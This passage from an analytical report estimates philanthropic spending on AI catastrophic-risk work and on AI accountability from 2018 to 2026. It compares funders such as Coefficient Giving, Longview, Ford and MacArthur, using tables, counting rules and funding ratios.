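| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 30 | 100 | Guess, from a ceiling for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | Unknown | 60 | 100 | Guess, from a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 34 | 63 | 63 | Published recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | 45 | Organisers' forecast |
| AISTOF | 15 | 25 | 40 | Guess |
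| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 10 | 20 | Guess |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Unknown | 0 | 10 | Guess, from a multi-year pledge |
| Future of Life Institute | 7 | Unknown | Unknown | No figure |
| Manifund, without AISTOF's grants | 4 | 5 | 5 | Payments so far, extended to December |
| LTFF and its successor | 1 | 1 | 1 | Remaining funds |
| **Total** | **512** | **1,299** | **1,584** | |

Using Manifund's figure of $409 million for Coefficient, instead of $351 million, would raise the 2025 total to $570 million, the top of the range in the series. Much of the difference comes from the GCR Opportunities Fund, which would count only under the broad rule.

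Longview's $200 million is the largest guess. According to Manifund, Longview gave that figure as its 2026 target in hiring materials it has since removed. A later job posting said only that the year would be "substantially bigger" than 2025. The first version of the bulletin, in July, gives the higher figure some support because it estimated that Longview's giving had already tripled, which would take it from $60 million to $180 million.

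Macroscopic plans to give "up to" $100 million, but that covers all its focus areas, including animal welfare, so the amount for AI is almost certainly lower. Astralis hoped to "mobilize" about $100 million by December, which could mean raising money rather than granting it. It raised and granted more than $30 million in its first 18 months, and some of that probably belongs in 2025, for which the table has no figure.

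Schmidt Sciences, a foundation funded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, ran three calls for AI safety proposals in 2026 but had not announced any winners by November. The German investor Jan Beckers launched the GTR fund in September with a pledge of €50 million over three to seven years, or about €7–17 million a year. The fund had little time to spend money before the end of 2026.

Lightcone Commons expected its first round to grant about $45 million. The amounts in its original list of funders add up to about $24 million, so at least $20 million must come from larger contributions than those listed or from donors it hasn't named. Some of that money could already be counted in another funder's row.

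Double counting of advised gifts is harder to remove. Coefficient Giving and Longview both advise donors who make their own grants, and Coefficient refers some of its donors to Longview and AISTOF. Two advisers could each claim credit for the same gift, and neither publishes enough detail to check.

The Coefficient row matters most because it makes up nearly two thirds of even the high total. In August alone, Coefficient committed $352 million of the forecast $1 billion, but by November outsiders could trace only about $527 million in grants. If Coefficient ends the year at $800 million, the total falls by $200 million.

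Coefficient also invests in companies. Manifund reports that Coefficient expects to invest hundreds of millions of dollars in for-profit AI and biosecurity firms by the end of 2027, and to donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that it has no financial interest in AI policy. If the $1 billion includes any of these investments, the AI total is too high by that amount.

Spreading multi-year grants over their terms has a larger effect. Treating Coefficient's grants as three-year grants would put its figure at about $506 million and the range for all the funders at roughly $0.8–1.1 billion.

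Manifund's Trace database provides a rough check on the yearly estimates here. By November 2026 it listed $3.5 billion of AI safety funding, while the estimates total about $2.6 billion, including all of 2026. Trace's total should be higher because it also counts money from governments and the OpenAI Foundation, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the estimates for the early years are more likely too low than too high.

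### The OpenAI Foundation

The series excludes the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Manifund estimates that the foundation will give $250 million to AI safety in 2026, which would make it the second-largest funder that year. Including it would raise the total from $1.3–1.6 billion to about $1.5–1.8 billion.

The estimate is based on little evidence. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs the foundation's programme for what it calls AI resilience. In June, he wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for this work. By November, the foundation had still not published a list of the grants.

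The programme is also broader than catastrophic risk. It covers engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. Work on keeping models under human control clearly fits the definition, while research on how chatbots affect children is closer to accountability. Without a breakdown, outsiders can't tell how much of the $130 million is for each.

The foundation has paid out much less than it has approved. Manifund cites a September report by the news site Inside Philanthropy that the foundation had approved over $750 million in grant agreements across all its programmes and paid out nearly $200 million, or about 27%. At that rate, about $67 million of the $250 million would have reached grantees. The foundation's goal of $1 billion in a year counts approvals, so it could meet the goal with much of the money still unpaid.

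Manifund records zero catastrophic-risk funding from the OpenAI Foundation in 2025, although the foundation was already making AI-related grants. The foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reports $40.5 million in December 2025 for 208 community organisations across the United States. The zero is correct because those grants were unrestricted and aimed to strengthen communities and widen access to AI's benefits.

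The comparison excludes the foundation because its wealth depends on the value of OpenAI, and money from AI companies is already left out. Including it would also suggest that philanthropists had become more worried in 2026, when part of the increase came from a company's restructuring. There is still a reasonable argument for including it, since a grant for alignment research supports the same work whoever pays for it.

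### Why giving grew so quickly

Coefficient's commitments roughly doubled from 2024 to 2025, and it forecasts that they will almost triple in 2026.

Funding for technical research rose from $46 million to $157 million in 2025, accounting for about 60% of the year's growth. Open Philanthropy had concluded that it had spent too slowly in 2024. It blamed trouble hiring senior staff and disappointment with the results of earlier technical grants, and said it had not recognised quickly enough that better AI models were making safety experiments more useful. It opened a call for proposals with at least $40 million set aside. By the end of 2025 its technical team had made more than 200 grants, averaging less than $800,000.

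Grants became much larger in 2026. Coefficient Giving's main AI fund listed 189 grants in 2025, averaging $1.7 million, and 75 in 2026 by November, averaging $3.2 million. The 2026 average would be higher if the list included the $160 million for Resolution. Coefficient says that most of the grants over $20 million it has ever made for global catastrophic risks date from 2026. Project Tailwind, its new call for founders of AI safety organisations, offers from $200,000 to more than $200 million.

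Approval also became quicker. A typical grant now needs the active agreement of one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Coefficient approved the $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's institute 12 days after the first conversation. Coefficient describes staff time as the main limit on its work, so faster decisions probably raised the total. They also leave less time to find problems with a grant, and it's too early to know whether the quality of grants has suffered.

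Both changes stem from a belief that powerful AI may arrive soon. The head of Coefficient Giving's work on AI safety and biosecurity cites progress in AI capabilities, the rise of coding agents and the revenue growth of AI companies as reasons to expect it sooner than before. This belief seems to have changed budgets quickly. In March 2026 Coefficient warned that its AI giving might not "increase dramatically" that year, because staff might spend their time setting up organisations that could use more money in 2027 and 2028. Six months later it expected to give almost three times as much as in 2025.

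GiveWell reports that Good Ventures also had more assets and wanted to spend them faster, which helps explain why Coefficient increased its giving to other causes at the same time. AI received about a tenth of effective altruism's money in 2019, and up to a third of Coefficient's by 2025.

Coefficient also expects new donors and wants organisations to be large enough to use those donors' money well. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, the announcement of a public database of funding opportunities, predicts billions of dollars for AI safety, some of it from employees of AI companies. Stan estimates that $40 billion a year depends on the two stock market listings, about 25 times the high estimate for 2026.

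### How much depends on one couple

Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz supply most of Coefficient's money through Good Ventures. Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an interview with Tuna, says the couple have given away more than $5 billion through the foundation. Moskovitz also gives separately, with $29 million in SFF's main 2026 round and about $5 million planned for the first round of Lightcone Commons.

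Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz's share of the total depends on how much of Coefficient's AI money comes from other donors, a figure Coefficient doesn't publish. Across all causes, other donors supplied over $200 million of the more than $1 billion that Coefficient directed in 2025, or about 20%. If they supplied the same share of its AI money, the couple gave about $281 million of the $512 million total for 2025, or 55%. If all of Coefficient's AI money came from the couple, their share was 69%.

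Under the same assumptions, their estimated giving for 2026 is $834 million to $1,034 million, which is 53–65% of the high total and 64–80% of the low one. Their share falls only if Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis carry out their plans in full. Jaan Tallinn, the next largest individual donor with a published figure, accounts for about $44 million, or around 3%, through SFF and Lightcone Commons. That figure includes his conditional $10 million.

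The field was probably less concentrated in 2023, when SFF's $30 million was more than a third of the documented total. SFF's giving has since doubled, but its share in 2026 is 4–5% because Coefficient has grown much faster. Some of the apparent fall in SFF's share comes from the undercount of Open Philanthropy's grants in 2023.

Coefficient Giving regards this concentration as a problem and has asked other donors to fund what it overlooks. Good Ventures chooses not to fund some groups that Coefficient thinks are worth supporting, such as certain conservative organisations working on AI policy. Many of Coefficient's top grantees also want no more than half their money to come from a single source. Each dollar they receive from another donor can therefore allow Good Ventures to give one more, so a shortage of other donors limits how much Good Ventures can usefully give.

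The couple's funding also depends on whether they continue to agree about what matters. Tuna told Stanford PACS that for most of her time in philanthropy she cared most about global health, and that she came to see AI as urgent only as the evidence accumulated. If she and Moskovitz changed their minds again, the field would lose at least twice the share of its funding that it lost when FTX collapsed.

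## What mainstream foundations spent on AI accountability, 2018 to 2026

Mainstream foundations probably gave about $20 million a year for AI accountability in 2018 and 2019, about $50 million in 2023 and about $90 million in 2026. The evidence for these figures is much weaker than for the catastrophic-risk funders, because few of these foundations publish an AI budget. The estimates rely on the size of broader technology programmes, assumptions about what share of it concerns AI, and a few documented grants.

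The table gives a total for each of the three counting rules, in millions of dollars. The totals were calculated for this comparison and rounded to the nearest $5 million. The last column shows how much of the middle figure comes from grants that funders have announced or reported; the rest of that figure is inferred.

| Year | Narrow | Middle | Broad | Documented part of the middle figure |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
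| 2018–19, yearly average | 10 | 20 | 30 | Almost none |
| 2021–22, yearly average | 25 | 45 | 70 | About 4 |
| 2023 | 25 | 50 | 105 | About 2 |
| 2025 | 50 | 85 | 120 | About 26 |
| 2026 | 50 | 90 | 125 | About 11 |

The narrow and broad figures differ only because they use different counting rules. If the assumptions about AI's share are badly wrong, the true figure could fall outside the range between them.

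### Published totals

The nearest published total covers all human rights work. Devex's *Record human rights funding just a sliver of all philanthropic giving* reports that the Human Rights Funders Network and Candid counted a record $3.7 billion in such funding, or 2% of giving. The count predates ChatGPT. The middle estimate for 2018–19 is about half a percent of that sum, so AI grants could double without visibly changing the total. A human rights total would also exclude some AI accountability grants, such as those for journalism or education.

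Journalists have described the size of the field only loosely. In July 2023 The Chronicle of Philanthropy wrote that philanthropists had committed "hundreds of millions" of dollars to ethical AI, without giving a period or a list of grants. Its 2025 article *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* says that "only a tiny sliver" of philanthropy goes to the governance of technology. Both descriptions can be true, since US foundations give away many billions of dollars a year. An Inside Philanthropy article also surveys who funds AI regulation and safety. Longterm Wiki's summary of it lists the kinds of donors and recipients but gives no total.

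One European pooled fund publishes a running total of its grants, which helps in checking individual years. Estimates of all other funding have to start from single grants and programmes.

### Early grants

The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative at Harvard and MIT is the largest early example, at $26 million, but it may not belong in a series that starts in 2018. The Chronicle's 2023 article describes the money as received between 2017 and 2022, while its 2025 article says the initiative had raised the full amount by 2017. Both can be true if the donors pledged the money in 2017 and paid it over the following years.

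The series counts grants in the year of approval, so it leaves out the $26 million. Spreading the money evenly over six years would add $4.3 million a year and raise the middle figure for 2018–19 from about $21 million to about $25 million. Some of the added money would come from Reid Hoffman, an individual donor rather than a foundation.

The best-known accountability organisations started with much less. The Distributed AI Research (DAIR) Institute launched in 2021 with $3.7 million from five funders, an average of $740,000 each. The Algorithmic Justice League received at least $1.9 million, an average of under $400,000 per funder, probably over several years. Even if all of the League's money arrived between 2018 and 2022, the two organisations' combined funding averaged only about $1.1 million a year over that period.

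Other grants from this period are harder to count. In 2021 the Kavli Foundation, which mainly supports science, committed $1.5 million over five years to each of two centres for scientific ethics, at Berkeley and Cambridge. AI was one of the centres' priorities, so at most $3 million would count under the broad rule.

### Ford

Ford has the best-documented technology programme of the large foundations. Ford Foundation's *Technology & Society* (2021), a summary of the programme published that January, lists four sums:

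- an annual budget of $14 million
- $7 million for international work
- $38 million under BUILD, which typically gives organisations five years of flexible support
- a $50 million fund for public interest technology, covering 2020 to 2022

If these sums were separate and the BUILD money was spread over five years, the programme had about $45 million a year. It had less if the annual budget already included the international money.

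Ford awarded considerably more than that in 2022. Ford Foundation's *Awarded grants* lists $65.7 million for 132 US technology grants and $3.7 million for 13 international ones. The total of $69.4 million was almost 10% of the $715 million Ford granted that year. Some of the difference probably comes from multi-year grants, which the awards figure would include in full. Ford also warns that its programme totals can overlap.

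Most of this money was not for AI. The 2021 summary lists seven policy aims: broadband access, net neutrality, limits on surveillance, privacy rights, preventing algorithmic bias, balancing free speech against disinformation, and competition among technology companies. Only algorithmic bias is plainly about AI, so under the narrow rule the estimate counts one seventh of the programme as AI funding. The middle rule counts two sevenths, because work on surveillance includes facial recognition, and the broad rule counts three sevenths by adding privacy. For 2022, the narrow, middle and broad rules give about $10 million, $20 million and $30 million.

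Nobody outside Ford knows whether the aims received equal shares. Broadband may well have received more than a seventh, but the summary's one example of a grantee project is a group of civil rights and technology advocates that confronts bias in automated decisions. Ford credits the group's work with helping to bring about city and state bans on facial recognition. Ford's separate programme on the future of work, which granted $59.7 million in 2022, probably also paid for some research on AI and jobs. The estimate leaves out that research because there is no basis for deciding how much of the programme's spending to count.

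For later years, only Ford's overall giving is available. Ford Foundation's *2024 Audited Financial Statements* (2024) show $607.4 million of grants approved in 2023 and $770.7 million in 2024. If technology kept its 2022 share, it received about $59 million in 2023 and $75 million in 2024. The estimate uses $75 million again for 2025 and 2026. It also adds one seventh to AI's share under each rule, because AI has become much more central to technology policy since 2022. The result is $21 million under the narrow rule, $32 million under the middle one and $43 million under the broad one.

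Ford accounts for at least a third of the middle total in every period, so these assumptions matter more than any others in the series. Keeping AI's share at two sevenths in 2025 would lower that year's middle total by about $11 million.

### MacArthur

Sears and Castleberry, who work on MacArthur's technology programme, write in *Oversight to Advance a People Centered Future with AI* that the foundation has funded work on the social effects of AI for "the better part of a decade". When the programme adopted its first strategy for supporting the field, in 2020, the people and organisations doing the work did not think of themselves as a field. Early grants are hard to find because many went to groups that described their work as civil rights, journalism or internet policy.

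The MacArthur Foundation's *Technology in the Public Interest* programme is now mostly about AI. The foundation describes the programme's purpose as strengthening AI oversight and innovation in AI governance, with evaluation, auditing and accountability as the main concerns. Nearly all of that work would count even under the narrow rule, but the programme's total size is unclear.

The best evidence is the $10 million package that MacArthur announced after the launch of Humanity AI. At most $9.5 million of it counts under the middle rule, because the $500,000 for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group is for building AI infrastructure. The estimate for 2025 is $15 million, which includes the package and about $5 million for other grants. The estimate for 2026 is the same, by assumption. The earlier figures, which rise from $3 million a year in 2018–19 to $7 million in 2023, are guesses.

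Kindora's *Chicago Commitment*, a profile on a grant-search site, mentions another $10 million that MacArthur paid to Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors for "the governance of artificial intelligence in the public interest". This could be MacArthur's contribution to Humanity AI's pooled fund, so the middle estimate excludes it to avoid double counting.

### The other foundations

Omidyar Network's published total covers all its causes since it began, so it doesn't show what the network gives to AI work in a year. Some of its most direct challenges to technology companies may not appear in grant records. According to the Chronicle's 2025 article, it supported antitrust lawsuits against Google and helped to petition California's attorney general to examine OpenAI's conversion from a nonprofit. Spending on both would count as accountability funding if the amounts were known. The network also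 bought a stake in Anthropic in 2024, with the stated aim of maintaining the company's ethical commitments, but that doesn't count because it was an investment.

Pierre Omidyar's giving is also split among several organisations, so a search for "Omidyar Network" would miss the support from Luminate and AI Collaborative. Luminate gave $1 million to the European AI & Society Fund, a pooled fund for civil society groups, and AI Collaborative, a newer body, supports the fund too.

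Open Society and Mozilla appear mainly as partners in joint projects. Open Society helped launch DAIR, Mozilla supported the Algorithmic Justice League, and both contributed to the European fund. These projects don't show how much either foundation spends on AI overall.

In May 2023 Knight announced $30 million for a new institute on ethical technology at Georgetown University, meant to inform policymakers. The institute covers technology in general, so the money counts only under the broad rule. It is the main reason the broad figure for 2023 is more than twice the middle one. Without it, the broad figure would be about $75 million.

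Hewlett gave early money to the Harvard and MIT initiative but still seems to be building a programme. Eli Sugarman, its director of special projects, refers to Hewlett's "emerging AI grantmaking" in the European AI & Society Fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*.

The Packard Foundation gave $200,000 in 2025 for the Carnegie Endowment's research on AI and democracy. Packard's *Council on Foreign Relations* records another $150,000 in 2026 for LEAD AI, which brings together officials, academics and civil society groups to discuss the ethics of AI in war and surveillance. These two grants total $350,000, less than the $450,000 that Packard gave to the International Dialogues on AI Safety over the same two years. On these records, Packard, a founding member of Humanity AI, has given more to prevent catastrophe than to hold AI companies and governments to account, though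 it may have made other accountability grants under headings that don't mention AI.

The estimate has to use a single combined guess for Omidyar Network, Luminate, Open Society, Mozilla, Knight and Hewlett. The guess starts from the $200 million that ten foundations announced in 2023. If that sum covered 2018 to 2023, the ten gave an average of about $33 million a year. Ford and MacArthur account for about $18 million of this in the estimates here, which leaves about $15 million for the others. The guess for the six foundations is $10 million a year in 2018–19, $15 million in 2021–23 and $20 million after that.

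This is weak evidence because the ten foundations in the announcement are not the same as those in the estimate, and the $200 million included some uses of AI for good. If the $200 million covered only three years, the remainder would be more than twice as large, and the guess would be much too low.

### European pooled funding

The European AI & Society Fund gives far less than Ford but has the clearest accounts of any funder here. Foundations set it up in 2020 to help civil society groups influence AI policy, and almost all of its grants would count under the narrow rule.

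The European AI & Society Fund's first open call began with €1 million and grew to €1.55 million for 16 organisations, according to the King Baudouin Foundation, one of the fund's donors. In 2022 the fund gave €1.9 million to 14 more organisations for two years, and €560,000 to extend the original 16 grants. The fund's *Annual Report December 2021* (2023) gives a total of almost €4.3 million for the first three calls. Subtracting the 2022 grants and the extensions leaves about €1.8 million for 2021, including a smaller round on technology used against COVID-19.

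European AI & Society Fund's *Annual report 2023* (2024) gives €1.8 million for that year, and European AI & Society Fund's *Our impact in 2024* gives €3.5 million for the next. The only figure for 2025, €4 million, comes from a commercial listing by Granted AI. That would normally be a poor source, but it passes a simple check:

€4.3 million + €1.8 million + €3.5 million + €4.0 million = €13.6 million

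This matches the total that the fund says it has awarded since 2020. The 2025 figure is therefore probably right.

Two sums are known for 2026. European AI & Society Fund's *€1.8 million to sustain 14 public interest organisations redirecting AI* announces two-year renewals, apparently from early in the year. DevelopmentAid's *Call for proposals* (2026) lists the fund's new €2 million programme, which opened in August, to help groups change how the public talks about AI. They total €3.8 million if the fund awards the second sum before the end of December and did not already count the renewals in 2025.

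A related fund, Civitates, supports European democracy. The Network of European Foundations, which hosts both funds, reports that it is renewing 25 grants worth €3.5 million in 2026, divided among civic power, media, and technology and democracy. Only the technology and democracy grants are likely to include much AI work, so the broad estimate includes a third of the money, about $1.3 million, and the other estimates include none.

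Money in these pools can also be counted in the donors' own totals. For example, Ford Foundation's *Network of European Foundations for Innovative Cooperation* records $450,000 for the AI fund from June 2025 to May 2028. The estimate doesn't correct for this double counting because the known transfers are too small to change a rounded total.

### Adding up the middle estimate

The next table shows the middle estimate for each funder in millions of dollars, with euros converted at $1.10. It adds the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, whose 2025 grants are the only full list sorted under all three rules. The foundation announced $73.5 million for 2024, close to its 2025 total, and the Chronicle reports a commitment of $40 million in 2021. Its estimates for earlier years assume the same accountability share as in 2025. They may be too high, since the foundation described the 2021 money as helping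 nonprofits to use AI and data.

| Funder | 2018–19 | 2021–22 | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 | Basis |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Ford | 8 | 16 | 17 | 32 | 32 | Programme size, with an assumed AI share |
| MacArthur | 3 | 5 | 7 | 15 | 15 | One announced package in 2025, otherwise guesses |
| Omidyar Network, Luminate, Open Society, Mozilla, Knight and Hewlett | 10 | 15 | 15 | 20 | 20 | Guess based on the 2023 announcement |
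| Packard | 0 | 0 | 0 | under 1 | under 1 | Two grant records |
| Patrick J. McGovern Foundation | 0 | 7 | 10 | 12 | 12 | Grant list for 2025, its shares applied to other years |
| European AI & Society Fund | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | Its own reports, mostly |
| Humanity AI pooled fund | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | Announced grants |
| **Total** | **21** | **45** | **51** | **83** | **90** | |

The zeros for Packard before 2025 and McGovern in 2018–19 reflect a lack of evidence, and either foundation may have made grants that would count. Kapor, Rockefeller and the Democracy Fund have no line, although each has supported this kind of work, so the total is more likely to be too low for the early years.

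The narrow and broad totals use the sevenths for Ford and the coded list for McGovern. For MacArthur and the group of six, the narrow figure is half the middle figure, and the broad figure is 1.5 times the middle figure. These ratios are based on McGovern's list, where the narrow total was 55% of the middle total and the broad total was 163% of it.

The amount counted as accountability funding can depend heavily on the rule used, even for Humanity AI, a pooled fund dedicated to AI's effects on people. Of the $8 million in its first round, $2.5 million clearly counts under the narrow rule: $500,000 each for the AI Now Institute, the Center for Democracy and Technology, DAIR, the Partnership on AI and TechEquity. The middle rule adds the Pulitzer Center's work with journalists, the Council on Foreign Relations and the $3 million AI Civics project, for a total of $6.5 million. The broad rule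 also includes Student Defense, which is writing guidance for colleges adopting AI, for a total of $7 million.

The pool also gave $500,000 to Kinfolk Tech "to reimagine how people remember through art, technology, and collective power", which isn't obviously about the harms of AI. The coalition includes humanities funders, so it will probably make more grants of this kind.

### After ChatGPT

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, foundations made announcements faster than documented grants. During 2023, Knight promised its institute, ten foundations announced their $200 million, and MacArthur and the Adessium Foundation joined the European AI & Society Fund. But the fund's grants fell that year from about €2.5 million to €1.8 million, and Ford's total grantmaking was about 15% lower than in 2022.

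The fall in Europe was mostly due to timing. The fund awarded two-year grants in November 2022, which count in full toward 2022, and many of its grantees used the money in 2023 to lobby on the European Union's AI Act. Its new grants then almost doubled in 2024. A similar delay at larger foundations would explain why the middle estimate rises only from $45 million to $51 million in 2023, but much more by 2025.

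In 2021 and 2022, the European AI & Society Fund paid organisations to learn about AI policy and take part in debates over new laws. After negotiators agreed on the AI Act, it shifted its funding to enforcement. Its news page describes €2 million for 15 projects to hold governments, employers and companies to account for harms, along with ten grants on carrying out the Act. MacArthur's emphasis on auditing and evaluation fits the same pattern. This kind of work may cost more per project, since it involves lawsuits and technical tests as well as policy papers.

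### The rise in 2025 and 2026

The middle estimate grows by about $32 million between 2023 and 2025, including $15 million from Ford and $8 million from MacArthur. Ford's growth comes entirely from assumptions about its technology budget and AI's share of it, while MacArthur's is at least partly documented. Fundraising by the European fund gives some independent support for an upward trend. Its partners contributed just over €7.5 million from 2020 to the end of 2023, and it later raised €10 million in 18 months. The Dutch lottery foundation Postcode Loterij alone gave €1 million.

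The further rise in 2026, from $83 million to $90 million, comes entirely from the Humanity AI pool. The estimate includes no increase in the coalition members' other giving, because it is unclear how much of the pledge is new money. According to MacArthur's programme page, grants from its existing technology programme contribute to its commitments to both Humanity AI and Current AI, an international partnership. A single grant could therefore count towards both commitments without increasing MacArthur's AI budget.

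If the coalition did spend $100 million in 2026 and all of it counted, the year's total would be roughly $140 million, higher than any of the estimates here. That total includes the broad figures for McGovern and the European funds, and half of the broad figure for the group of six. There is no sign yet of spending at that rate. Awards from the pool's open call could still add as much as $10 million in December.

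### What limits growth

US law requires a private foundation to spend at least about 5% of the value of its investments each year on grants and related costs. A foundation that plans to exist forever has reason not to spend much more, because spending more than its investments earn would eventually use up its endowment. Unless the endowment grows, the foundation then has to fund a new programme with money from an old one.

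Ford's 2024 finances show that a foundation can sometimes spend more than the rule requires without shrinking its endowment. Grantable's *The Ford Foundation*, which summarises the foundation's tax returns, lists total assets of $17.5 billion that year and $1.10 billion of "qualifying distributions", the spending that counts towards the requirement. Five percent of the assets would be about $870 million, so Ford spent roughly a quarter more than it had to. Its net assets still grew by $562 million because its investments earned $1.55 billion. Ford could have doubled its estimated AI giving that year without cutting any other programme or shrinking its endowment. It would have much less room to do so after a year of poor returns.

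Competition from other causes is probably a tighter limit. In 2022 Ford granted $269 million for civic engagement and government and $141 million for gender, racial and ethnic justice, compared with $69 million for technology of all kinds. DevelopmentAid's *Top grantees and funding priorities of the Ford Foundation in 2024-2025* found that civil and human rights were Ford's leading priority, at 19.6%. AI may affect all of these causes, but a programme officer working on voting rights already has grantees who depend on renewals.

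MacArthur faces the same choice. Kindora's profile lists $23 million in 2024 and $21 million in 2025 for one organisation that works to end homelessness. The $44 million total is more than four times MacArthur's $10 million package of AI grants. Foundations like these chose their main causes long before AI became prominent. To move money on a large scale, their boards would have to decide that AI mattered more than homelessness or criminal justice.

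There is little evidence that a lack of applicants limits funding. The European fund received 143 applications from 33 countries in 2022 and funded 14. In 2023 it could support only one in 20 proposals to its small-grants programme. These figures don't show how many proposals were good, but they suggest the fund could have spent more. Some larger groups have passed money on themselves. The European Disability Forum, for example, began making small grants after finding its members had no funding to work on AI.

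Some funders have also left. The European fund had 13 partners in 2022, gained two in 2023 and still had 13 at the end of that year, so two must have stopped contributing. It has worked with 20 funders since 2020 and now has 18, which is consistent with two having left. The fund has gained more partners than it has lost, but in 2023 grantees named the lack of sustainable, long-term funding as one of their main problems.

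Outside Europe and the United States, the wider digital rights field may be shrinking. Tech Policy Press' *How Civil Society Is Fighting to Protect Digital Rights Amid Global Crisis* describes groups with fewer resources and quotes MISA, a southern African media organisation, warning that its remaining support could collapse without renewed commitment from donors. Many groups that could monitor AI systems in poorer countries depend on digital rights funding. If a foundation moved money from digital rights to AI, the totals here would rise, but some of the same organisations would be no better off.

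## How the balance between the two shifted

In 2018 and 2019, catastrophic-risk funders gave about twice as much as mainstream foundations did for AI accountability. By 2025 they gave about six times as much, and in 2026 they will probably give 14 to 18 times as much. These ratios use the middle counting rule, and the table also includes the narrow and broad rules. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars, with yearly averages for the two-year periods. All the ratios were calculated for this report from the two series.

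| Year | Catastrophic risk | Accountability: narrow / middle / broad | Narrow ratio | Middle ratio | Broad ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2018–19 | 40 | 10 / 20 / 30 | 2.2–4.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 2021–22 | 100–115 | 25 / 45 / 70 | 4.0–4.6 | 2.2–2.6 | 1.4–1.6 |
| 2023 | 80 | 25 / 50 / 105 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 2025 | 510–570 | 50 / 85 / 120 | 10–11 | 6.0–6.7 | 4.3–4.8 |
| 2026 | 1,300–1,600 | 50 / 90 / 125 | 26–32 | 14–18 | 10–13 |

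The rules mostly change the accountability figures, because the sources behind the catastrophic-risk totals rarely list the individual grants needed to apply them. But the narrow rule does exclude one large catastrophic-risk grant, Open Philanthropy's $55 million to CSET, a think tank at Georgetown. If 80,000 Hours included that grant in its three-year average, removing it cuts the 2018–19 catastrophic-risk figure from $40 million to $22 million and the narrow ratio from 4.0 to 2.2.

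### The arithmetic for 2025

The catastrophic-risk total for 2025 adds Coefficient Giving, Longview, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), Macroscopic, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Schmidt Sciences, the Future of Life Institute, Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund, in that order:

351 + 60 + 34 + 30 + 15 + 10 + 7 + 4 + 1 = $512 million

The accountability total under the middle rule adds Ford, the group of six foundations that share one estimate, MacArthur, McGovern and the European AI & Society Fund:

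32 + 20 + 15 + 12 + 4 = $83 million

Dividing the catastrophic-risk total by the accountability total gives a ratio of 6.2. Using $409 million for Coefficient instead of $351 million raises the catastrophic-risk total to $570 million and the ratio to 6.9. The table's ratios are slightly lower because they use the rounded accountability total of $85 million.

Headline figures give nearly the same ratio. Humanity AI's pledge averages $100 million a year, and the funders in Manifund's bulletin gave about $566 million in 2025, or 5.7 times as much. The agreement is partly luck. The $100 million omits foundations outside the coalition, which makes the ratio too high, but it also covers education and the arts and is mostly still a promise, which makes the ratio too low. The $566 million includes a Coefficient fund for catastrophes of every kind, which also makes the ratio too high.

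### When the gap opened

Between 2018–19 and 2026, accountability funding grew about 4.5-fold, while catastrophic-risk funding grew 32- to 40-fold. Most of the change in the ratio between them came after 2023. The accountability series has no figure for 2024, but a value halfway between the figures before and after it would put that year's ratio at 3.1 to 3.6.

The ratio for 2023 is probably too low. Open Philanthropy's technical grants barely grew between 2023 and 2024, and in 2024 it also gave $122 million for security and field-building. If it gave as much for those purposes in 2023, the catastrophic-risk total for that year was about $200 million instead of $80 million, and the middle ratio was 4 to 1. This is an upper limit, since nobody has published the real figure. If it is nearly right, the gap began to widen earlier than the table shows, and the rise to 2025 was less sudden.

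### Which choices move the ratio most

The next table shows how the 2026 ratio under the middle rule changes when we vary one part of the estimate in each row. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Change | Catastrophic risk | Accountability | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 1,300–1,600 | 90 | 14–18 |
| Count all of McGovern's AI grants | 1,300–1,600 | 141 | 9–11 |
| Spread grants over three years | 805–1,090 | 81 | 10–13 |
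| Include the OpenAI Foundation | 1,550–1,830 | 90 | 17–20 |
| Count Humanity AI's pledge as if spent | 1,300–1,600 | 140 | 9–11 |
| Use Coefficient's public grants list, not its forecast | 590–870 | 90 | 7–10 |
| Count only documented accountability grants | 1,300–1,600 | 11 | 118–145 |

Including the OpenAI Foundation makes the least difference, even with Manifund's full guess of $250 million.

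Spreading grants over their terms has a larger effect, nearly all of it on the catastrophic-risk side. The row's figures are based on three-year terms for Coefficient's grants and all accountability grants, and on the halfway value for accountability in 2024. Accountability funding falls only from $90 million to $81 million, because spreading grants over several years changes a slow-growing total very little.

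The AI-for-good row applies the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's 2025 grant list to 2026. Devex's *McGovern Foundation's AI grants prioritize institutions over breakthroughs* (2025) illustrates the kind of work such a count would include. One grantee, Direct Relief, uses machine learning to improve its forecasts for humanitarian medical work. The foundation's own list also includes $400,000 for modelling tools for removing carbon from the ocean. Including all these grants would have lowered the 2025 ratio from between 6 and 7 to about 4. Roughly six more foundations with AI grants on McGovern's scale would have been needed to make the two sides equal that year. That much AI-for-good money may well exist, but nobody has a reliable total.

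Gaps in the records have the largest effect on the ratio of catastrophic-risk funding to accountability funding, and can make it too low or too high. Coefficient's public list in November 2026 showed $287 million instead of the forecast $1 billion. Counting only the accountability grants that funders had announced gives $11 million and a ratio above 100.

The estimate of one funder's giving can change by more than the broad accountability total for the year. Manifund's earlier bulletin noted that a figure on Longview's website had risen from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June, and doubled that increase to estimate Longview's 2026 giving at $350 million. By November the estimate was $200 million, a drop of $150 million.

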